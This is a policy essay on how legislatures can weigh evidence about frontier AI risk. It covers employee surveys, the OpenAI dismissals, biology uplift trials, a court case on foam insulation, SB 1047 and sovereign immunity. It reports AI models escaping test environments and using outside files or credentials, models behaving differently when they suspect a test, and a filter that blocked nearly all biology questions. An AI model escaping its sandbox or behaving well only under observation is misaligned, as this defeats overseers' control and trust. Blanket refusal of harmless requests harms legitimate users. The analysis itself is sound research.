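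The survey question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", but the headline described the whole 82 percent as silent about safety. An engineer who let an inflated sales claim pass would count toward that figure. Before citing it, a legislator would need to know how many people Movchan asked, how it found them, how many replied and how many worked for frontier developers. The survey also asked for opinions, and 72 percent said they would support a pause in AI capability.

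The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people in the AI industry who raise concerns, has designed a survey for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and a few trivial questions that only insiders could answer help screen out impostors. Anyone at the six companies who hears about the survey can take it, so it will be hard to calculate a response rate. In the invitation, AIWI promises to collect no metadata but then says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Nervous employees who notice the contradiction might decide not to respond.

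Employers can make this research harder. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about whistleblowing channels. A state would find it easier to survey employees, because it could require developers to give them an official questionnaire.

A petition is a weaker source than a survey, because people who don't sign may disagree or may never have seen it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of automated AI development, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier developers, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three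 Safety Researchers*. The signatures show that concern inside the companies goes well beyond a few dissidents, but they don't show what employees who didn't sign think.

For the example duty, the most useful survey would ask corporate security teams whether, in the past year, they had found an AI agent in a system it had no permission to enter. The question is about an event, and the teams could check their logs before answering.

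### The people who don't answer

Suppose a state sends a questionnaire to 1,000 safety staff at frontier developers. Two hundred answer, and 60 of them report a concern that they kept to themselves. That is 30 percent of respondents, and 30 percent will be the headline. But if none of the other 800 has such a concern, the true share is only 6 percent, and if all of them do, it is 86 percent:

- lowest: 60 / 1,000 = 6 percent
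- highest: (60 + 800) / 1,000 = 86 percent

The margin of error that pollsters usually report doesn't account for this problem. It would be about six points for a random sample of 200 from these 1,000 people, giving a range of 24 to 36 percent, but these 200 chose to respond. Staff with a grievance may be especially keen to answer, which would make 30 percent too high, while those most afraid of their employer may delete the email, which would make it too low. We can't tell from the 200 answers alone which effect is stronger.

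A small random follow-up helps far more than a large number of extra volunteers. Suppose the state picks 100 of the 800 at random, offers each a private interview and persuades 90 to talk. Nine of them report a concern. Depending on the ten who still refuse, between 9 and 19 of the 100 have a concern, which gives an estimate of 72 to 152 among the 800. Adding the original 60 brings the total to between 132 and 212, or 13 to 21 percent of all staff. Sampling error widens that range somewhat, but it is still much narrower than 6 to 86 percent.

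The lowest figure is sometimes enough to justify a rule. If sixty safety employees had each kept quiet about a serious danger, that would be a good reason to protect whistleblowers, even if the other 940 had nothing to report. The same answers would not show that most staff are afraid.

Companies also leave surveys unanswered. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to nine AI companies for its 2026 safety grades, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An average of the five completed surveys would describe the companies most willing to let outsiders examine them. The institute partly avoided this problem by basing its grades mainly on public documents and reporting.

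### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

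Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a joint letter the three published. In it, they said that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

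In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond anything in their letter but did not describe it, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and it agreed with the letter's call to keep models monitorable and work with outside assessors. In January, OpenAI (2026) had published a policy that protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety.

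Some politicians reacted before either side had given its account. Representative Greg Casar responded to the first news report by saying, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. He may turn out to be right, but neither that report nor anything the two sides have published since establishes it.

Korbak can testify directly to what OpenAI told him, but his explanation of why it made the decision is an inference from the warnings he had given. OpenAI knows its own reasons, but it has an obvious interest in how the public sees them, and it has released no evidence that outsiders could check. The January policy doesn't settle the question, because a company can break a good policy.

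A legislature therefore can't use this case to show that OpenAI retaliated, let alone that retaliation is common. But whichever side is right, three people who worked on catastrophic risk say they lost their jobs without a full explanation. A law could require developers to give such employees specific written reasons. This would be a small burden on an honest employer, and a court could examine the reasons in the next dispute.

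The case also shows that it is unclear which conversations are safe for employees. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. SB 53 protects reports about serious danger when they are made to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, so it probably doesn't cover a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR. A legislature could extend the protection to evaluators that the state has approved, with limits on what employees may share. It should state in its findings that OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals, because a finding that OpenAI punished whistleblowers might not survive a challenge.

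### More witnesses

Several witnesses are better than one if they know different things. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Irish Times, 2026) draws on a dozen employees of leading AI companies, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. A legislature can't add these numbers together, because the sources are mostly anonymous and some people may have spoken to both outlets. Much of what the sources say is opinion about the pace of development. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that his former employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He was well placed to judge the risk, but his statement doesn't describe an event that an investigator could confirm.

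Specific testimony is more useful, even when nobody can confirm it at first. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the State Department, that included private concerns from AI company employees. One employee worried that their company's containment measures could not stop a future, far more capable system from escaping, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. Two years later, models less capable than the one the employee feared were getting out of test environments at several companies. A regulator who had followed up the warning in 2024 would have been asking about the right problem, though the later escapes don't prove that the employee was right about their own company, which Gladstone didn't name.

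Someone has to be able to follow up on testimony. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) recommended a government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, partly to reassure companies that officials would handle trade secrets securely. Such an office could also check a witness's account against internal documents before a legislator repeated it in public.

AIWI found that in most of the whistleblower cases it had gathered, people raised the concern inside the company first and usually went outside only after that failed. This is good evidence that insiders don't rush to the press. But it can't show how often internal channels fail, because a collection of whistleblower cases would rarely include an employee whose manager fixed the problem.

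### How the California Report used history

There was little evidence of catastrophic harm from frontier AI when the California Report appeared in June 2025, so the report drew on older technologies, recounting three histories at length.

The designers of the early internet built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976 researchers had documented 339 computer-related crimes and proposed better security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that he meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of those machines within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and they became much harder to fix once businesses and the public depended on the network. Writers who studied this history concluded that early design choices last, and that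 governments should act while those choices are still open.

Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for public statements that emphasized doubt. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". A 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. The writers concluded from these two histories that companies should disclose what they know about risks, and that outsiders should check it.

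The tobacco and energy cases support that lesson well because companies in both industries had private evidence of danger, a financial reason to play it down and no duty to publish it. The internet case is different because researchers published their warnings and the network began as a government project. Disclosure did not fix the problem there because nobody with authority acted on the warnings, and the same could happen with reports of AI escapes.

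The writers selected moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. That is a sensible way to study how policy fails, but it cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be right, because serious harm followed in all three histories. They added shorter accounts of pesticides, building codes and seat belts to show that rules can work without ruining an industry. The dangers in those cases were also real, so none of the six cases is a false alarm.

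| | The danger was real | The danger was much smaller than feared |
|---|---|---|
| Rules came late or were weak | Internet security, tobacco, energy | None in the California Report; GPT-2 would fit |
| Rules came early or worked well | Pesticides, building codes, seat belts | None in the California Report; gene splicing would fit |

In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments because they feared creating dangerous new microbes. The US government issued strict laboratory guidelines in 1976, then relaxed most of them over the next few years as scientists concluded that the risk was lower than they had thought. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some episodes,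 such as the year 2000 computer problem, are hard to classify because few computers failed but companies had spent enormous sums to prevent failures.

Researchers could choose cases more fairly by fixing the selection rule before looking at the outcomes. For example, they could list every technology since 1950 that a national academy of sciences warned might cause mass harm, then count how many of the warnings came true. Opponents of regulation would have to accept the same list, so they could not choose only the false alarms.

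The missing cases matter more for some rules than for others. Tobacco companies' internal documents prove that an industry can know about a danger and hide it, and no number of false alarms elsewhere would change that. The writers said they weren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives, but a legislature can require reports of escapes without assuming bad motives. That requirement would be a light burden even if the danger were small. A cap on AI systems that design their own successors could be a heavy burden if the fear behind it were mistaken, so anyone using history to defend the cap would need to know how often such fears have been wrong.

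## Tests, experiments and forecasts when the harm has not happened

There is no known case of someone using an AI model to carry out a biological attack. A legislature that wants to prevent the first one has no incident to investigate, and the record of earlier warnings shows only that some were right and others wrong. The legislature therefore has to argue from tests, experiments and forecasts.

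A test score is not yet evidence of harm. Suppose a model gets most of the answers right in a virology exam. To get from there to a risk of attack, an advocate has to establish four things:

1. The model can do something dangerous in a test. This takes a realistic task, repeated often enough to rule out luck, on a version of the model that isn't refusing to help.
2. A real user could get the same help. This takes a study of people with roughly the skills of a likely attacker, because an expert may get answers from a model that a beginner wouldn't know how to ask for.
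3. The help would add to what that user could already do with search engines, textbooks and videos. Researchers call the difference "uplift", and measuring it requires a comparison group without the model.
4. Existing defences would not stop the result. These include the developer's filters, companies that screen orders for DNA, and the police. Somebody has to test them or document how they have failed.

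Doubts accumulate along the way. A legislature that is 80 percent confident of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only 41 percent confident of the conclusion:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

A ban on releasing models with dangerous biology skills would need support from all three kinds of evidence (tests, experiments and forecasts), but the example duty needs little of it because models have already escaped from test environments.

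### What a model can do in a test

Developers have plenty of evidence about their models' skills. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in 2026, describes automated tests that required the model to plan how to acquire a pathogen, answer virology questions that included images, and design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' screening. Experts also worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biology experts' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

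When experts disagree that widely, a legislature should find out how many took part, how the company chose them and why one found the model useless, rather than rely on their average.

Anthropic ran many of these tests on an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show what a customer could get from the finished product.

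The evidence of uplift is weaker. In one exercise, biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in using AI. Each team had an AI model and 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise could not measure how much it helped.

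Results for the next version, Mythos 5.2, were modestly better. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but asks what score would have put it above. A legislature could usefully ask the same question, because a reassuring conclusion is hard to check if the company hasn't said in advance which result would count as dangerous. thezvi also doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

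### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on uplift comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had spent no more than two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work. They assigned 76 to use only the internet and let the other 77 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

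Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Their tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assemble two rings of DNA and produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

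Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). An opponent of regulation could quote these figures accurately and still mislead a legislature, because so few people succeeded in either group. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

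Some results suggested that AI helped. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 63 percent of those without. This was one of several comparisons, so chance could explain it. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that model after seeing how few people had finished, which makes its estimate less convincing than the result of the analysis they had registered in advance.

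Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much AI helped. As the weeks passed, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. These results are a good reason to be wary of the claim by seven participants in Anthropic's exercise that they couldn't have managed without Claude.

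Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted the trial's result badly. They had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others to finish the core tasks. If a legislature had included those forecasts in its findings in spring 2025, a lawyer could have used the trial to challenge the findings a year later.

The trial's results may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything suspicious, but they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home. The models tested are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

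### Why Anthropic's classification can also be right

Anthropic treats its recent models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known chemical or biological weapons. This seems to directly contradict the trial, which tested people with similar backgrounds.

Hong and colleagues asked whether the data showed a benefit, and for the main outcome the data did not. Anthropic asks instead whether it can rule out a benefit. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, the company writes that it is difficult to be fully confident either way, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having this ability. It puts Claude Opus 5 in the same category.

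Claude Opus 4 allows an unusually direct comparison because it was one of the models available in the trial. Anthropic added safeguards against weapons work when it released the model in May 2025. The company has since described this as a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic science training with such work. The trial didn't rule that out either. A scientist can say that nobody has demonstrated uplift from the model, while a company with the same evidence can prudently act as if uplift exists.

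A legislature that cites Anthropic's classification therefore needs to keep the word "conservatively". A finding that frontier models "can help novices build biological weapons" would overstate Anthropic's claim. The legislature could accurately say that a leading developer can't exclude the danger and has accepted costs to guard against it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Turning away paying customers is better evidence than a statement of concern that a company takes a risk seriously, though it may also help the company's reputation.

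Anthropic says its models remain below its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, but it recently changed that threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people develop such weapons and now covers one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may already significantly help the relevant people. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but if a law's restrictions began when a model crossed the developer's own threshold, the developer could postpone them by changing the threshold. A legislature should write the threshold itself or have a regulator approve changes.

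### Whether the defences would hold

The trial also left out the developers' filters, so it can't show whether they work. Some people try to get past these filters. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological weapons filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that vetted them could not have screened out someone who wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic later used a model to search the roughly 133 million exchanges. Sixty-two looked high-risk, not counting transcripts by its own teams and from deliberate safety exercises. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

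An opponent of regulation can reasonably point out that the filters were off for eleven months and no attacker was discovered. This is only modest reassurance, because people paid to rate answers are not representative of people who want weapons. The disclosure is stronger evidence for outside checks on safeguards. Anthropic's first risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms, and the fault that disabled the filters also disabled the logs that would have revealed it. The company now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low, and believes there is a greater chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

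### Foam insulation and the rat study

A US agency has made a similar argument from tests in court, and the case shows how such an argument can go wrong. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a foam insulation from homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it gave off formaldehyde gas. Families complained of coughs, headaches and sore eyes, and an industry study had linked high doses of the gas to nasal cancer in rats.

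To estimate the cancer risk, the CPSC needed to know how much gas people breathed and how much cancer that amount would cause. It took the exposure from measurements in 1,164 insulated homes, which averaged 0.08 parts per million over the nine years after installation. It took the cancer rate from the rat study, in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing an average of 14.3 parts per million for two years, about 180 times the level in the homes. The CPSC used a computer model to extrapolate from the rats' exposure to the level in the homes, and estimated that nine years in an insulated home added a risk of between zero and 51 in a million. It then presented the top of that range as the risk.

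The Fifth Circuit's *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) struck down the ban. People had complained about the foam in 827 of the 1,164 homes, or 71 percent, so the measurements didn't describe an average insulated home. The CPSC could not explain why it had never tested homes chosen at random. Canadian figures mentioned in the opinion suggest how much this matters. Insulated homes that had been the subject of inquiries had 0.020 parts per million more formaldehyde than homes without the foam, while randomly selected insulated homes had only 0.006 more. (The CPSC objected that the Canadian study ignored the age of the foam.)

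The judges also refused to let one experiment on 240 rats support such an exact figure. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required," they wrote. They accepted that the complaints pointed to a real problem, but the complaints didn't show how likely an average resident was to get ill. The statute required the CPSC to weigh that likelihood against the cost of a ban.

The court's criticism of the evidence from homes is more convincing than its criticism of the rat study. Chance could have changed the number of cancers in the rats by about 15 either way, but that uncertainty is small compared with the assumptions needed to estimate the risk at a dose 180 times lower. The CPSC asked for a rehearing, alleging significant factual and legal errors, and the court refused. In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans, although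 that does not establish that formaldehyde from the foam was dangerous at the levels found in homes.

The manufacturers offered eleven studies of about 10,000 workers, none of which had found a significant increase in cancer. The judges replied that studies of that size would probably miss a risk of one in 20,000. A state could give the same answer to a developer who presented the trial by Hong and colleagues as proof that AI doesn't help novices.

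### How far model tests share the defect

Tests of AI models have one large advantage over the rat study: researchers can test the product itself. They don't have to extrapolate from rats to people, but it is uncertain whether a model that breaks out of a test environment would do the same in ordinary use.

Many model tests do resemble the complaint homes in that respect, because researchers choose conditions in which trouble is likely. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the test environment. In most of them, the model could finish its task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. A legislature can't treat either figure as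 the escape rate in everyday work, where most tasks don't require an escape and the environment should be stronger.

Comparing the two figures is more useful, since both models faced the same sort of test. But unlike the CPSC's rats, the models could suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could be a model behaving well because it suspects a test.

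Good results in a developer's own tests can also fail to carry over to real use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in internal checks and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. This example should worry a company that relies on its own tests to show that a model is safe as much as a state that relies on those tests to show that a model is dangerous.

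Outside review helps because a developer's conclusion may not follow from its results. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, which saw some non-public material, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim.

The benzene and foam cases suggest how to use numbers from tests. OSHA lost partly because it offered no estimate of the risk, and the CPSC lost with an estimate more precise than its data supported. An AI regulator should give a range, say which end it is relying on and list the assumptions that separate the two ends. It should also publish which version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had and the comparison group's results. A court might be even less patient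 with an AI regulator that didn't try to test a model on ordinary tasks, because it can often do so more cheaply than the CPSC could have visited random homes.

A legislature has more freedom than an agency. But relying on tests with the same weaknesses could still hurt a state's defense of its law if the law affected speech and a judge applied intermediate scrutiny.

### The veto of SB 1047

Even with better tests, lawmakers would still have to decide whether to act before the results are in. California argued about this in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

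Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, when a smaller specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and several colleagues had urged a veto, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom still agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

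The best case for Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is that lawmakers would have been guessing. The public evidence in 2024 consisted largely of exam-style tests and expert opinion, and a statute aimed at the wrong danger can last for decades. His objection about size looks weaker now, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects developers by the scale of their training. The important difference is that SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do, while SB 1047 could have stopped a release.

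SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to report certain incidents in which a model acted without a user's request and so raised the risk of serious harm. He now supports wider incident reporting because of the escapes of 2026. If he had signed the bill, the state might have some earlier reports to compare with those escapes.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a state may never get strong evidence of AI risks if it demands that evidence before requiring any disclosure. The companies that regulation would affect hold most of the evidence and fund much of the research. They also have a reason to avoid writing about dangers, because lawyers warn that a worried email can lose a lawsuit. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries benefited for years from calls for more research.

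Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on certain uses, from rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register a model, document its risks or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty sooner. They list 15 measures of the second kind.

This is mostly persuasive, but Casper and colleagues would require the least evidence for rules that only demand paperwork, while US courts often require more for those rules because compelled reports are speech. A state defending the example duty should therefore point to the known escapes before explaining what the reports would add.

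Companies can also object that 15 modest duties add up to a heavy one, and that governments will use the resulting documents to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do the most burdensome of these, and that lawmakers who tighten the rules because of new information are doing their job. The first reply is weaker, because a voluntary promise is easier to change than a statute and not every developer above a threshold has made one.

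Their paper mainly criticizes a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani, then a Stanford researcher, and 16 others. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposed milestones too vague to use, and point out that five of its authors had undisclosed industry ties. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't refute the argument. Bommasani's group asked for a high standard of evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily, and it also supported incident reporting. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group argued in *Science* that policy should actively generate evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who examine models. By then the two sides disagreed much more about how soon to impose restrictions than about reporting duties.

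### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, popularized the term "evidence dilemma" in January 2025 for the choice between acting early and waiting. The better choice can differ from rule to rule, as some invented figures illustrate.

Suppose a reporting duty costs developers $2 million a year, and the early warnings would prevent a tenth of the damage from a $1 billion disaster. The duty saves $100 million if the disaster would otherwise happen, so it is worth its cost if the annual chance of disaster is above 2 percent:

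2 / 100 = 0.02

Suppose that a cap on AI systems that design their successors costs society $5 billion a year in delayed benefits and would prevent half the damage from a disaster. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the cap would save only $500 million and could never be worth its cost. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the cap would save $500 billion, and would be worth its cost if the annual chance of the disaster were above 1 percent. Supporters of the cap therefore have to defend a forecast that the damage would be far more than $1 billion, as well as their estimate of the disaster's probability.

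The calculation leaves out what lawmakers might learn by waiting. Waiting makes more sense if good evidence is likely to arrive soon and the harm would be reversible. If a disaster would be permanent, or if nobody is collecting the evidence, waiting a year may achieve very little.

### The case against acting on forecasts

Some critics of catastrophic-risk rules think AI is less dangerous than its developers claim. Others raise a more serious objection. They accept much of the danger but argue that restricting developers is a poor defence against it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that rivals can match the leading models within months and that anyone can download many models. A restriction might therefore delay a determined attacker only briefly while denying everybody else a useful tool. To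 work, it would also have to cover downloadable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The essay instead recommends resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against an attack, whichever model the attacker used.

But a few months can matter if defenders use them, and the essay itself says that testing models before release could give them that time. Governments have also been slow to pay for resilience, as the essay notes, so a legislature can't assume it will be ready when a dangerous model arrives.

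The argument is also mainly about misuse. According to the essay, a rule needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The example duty does none of these, because escapes have happened, the developer was running the model, and the rule would be an ordinary statute. A ban on releasing models with biology skills would do at least the first two, because the feared attack hasn't happened and somebody other than the developer would carry it out.

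Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that drastic rules would make things much worse if the forecast of uncontrollable superintelligence behind them was wrong. Anthropic's biology filters are a small example of the harm precaution can do. Its near-total block on biology requests to Fable 5 must have turned away many students and scientists with harmless questions. Anthropic later narrowed the filters, and Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. A company can make that correction in a few months, but a legislature might take years, and by then some firms may have built a business around complying with the old rule and oppose changing it.

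But waiting also relies on a forecast that nothing irreversible will happen in the meantime. The people who said in 2024 that there was little evidence of danger described the evidence accurately. Anyone who concluded from this that models would stay under control was making a prediction, and the escapes two years later counted against it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI a transformative technology. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will adapt slowly and so limit the pace of change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which is the danger behind the proposed cap, and want to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written. They plan to repeat such tests as models improve.

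A legislature could build on that by passing a cap that takes effect only when a given test produces a specified result. A wrong forecast would then do less damage, because the cap would not take effect if the danger never came. Agreeing on the measurement would be difficult. Anthropic's own threshold refers to AI doubling the pace of its progress, and the company concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. thezvi disputes this, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. If the trigger were a doubling, whether the cap took effect would depend on who made the estimate, so the statute would have to name an independent evaluator and give it access to the company's records.

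## When evidence about private firms counts against governments, and the reverse

Accurate evidence may still be about the wrong party. The best-documented escapes from test environments involve a few private companies, and a legislature might want to use those escapes to justify a rule for other companies, or for state universities that run similar AI agents. The source party is the one the evidence describes, and the target party is the one the rule would bind.

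US courts have examined the use of evidence about one kind of party against another most closely in cases where the evidence was about a government or was used against one. Those cases concern disability, family leave, violence and voting, but opponents of an AI rule may quote them, and most apply to companies much less than they seem to. Judges in these cases have also accepted a body of evidence against one kind of party and rejected it against another.

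### When people can sue a state for money

Under state sovereign immunity, people usually can't sue a US state for money unless the state consents. The Eleventh Amendment's text covers only suits by citizens of other states or foreign countries, but the Supreme Court has long applied the same protection to suits by a state's own citizens. Cities and counties don't have this immunity.

Congress can lift the immunity, but generally not through its power to regulate commerce, the basis for most federal rules on business. With a few exceptions, such as bankruptcy, it has to rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny people due process or the equal protection of the laws and lets Congress enforce those guarantees. Because the amendment restricts states, Congress needs evidence that states have been violating it.

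The test comes from the Supreme Court's *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997). The city of Boerne, Texas, had refused under a historic preservation rule to let a Catholic church enlarge its building, which had become too small for the congregation. The archbishop sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a 1993 law that required governments to have a compelling reason for any substantial burden on religion, even one caused by an ordinary zoning rule.

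The Court held that Congress had exceeded its power over the states. Congress may forbid some conduct that is constitutional to prevent conduct that isn't, but there must be "congruence and proportionality" between the injury and the remedy. The hearings had described no episode of religious persecution in the United States in the previous 40 years. Most of the testimony was about general laws that happened to burden believers, such as rules on autopsies. The Act nevertheless covered every law at every level of government and had no end date.

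Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the Act's breadth was a more serious defect than the thin record behind it, because a remedy that broad would have needed an enormous problem to justify it. The Act still binds the federal government, which does not need the Fourteenth Amendment to set rules for itself.

In later cases the Court has applied the *Boerne* test in three steps:

1. Identify the constitutional right that Congress wants to protect.
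2. Look for a pattern of violations of that right by states.
3. Compare the remedy with the pattern.

### A large record with little about states

Patricia Garrett was a director of nursing at the University of Alabama's hospital in Birmingham. She took substantial leave for breast cancer treatment, and when she returned, her supervisor told her she would have to give up the job, so she moved to a lower-paid one. Milton Ash, a security officer for another Alabama agency, had asthma and asked for duties that would expose him to less smoke, but the agency did not arrange them. Both sued for money under the employment provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

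Before passing that Act, Congress held 13 hearings and created a task force that held more in every state, attended by over 30,000 people. Congress found that American society tended to isolate people with disabilities, and no Supreme Court justice disputed this.

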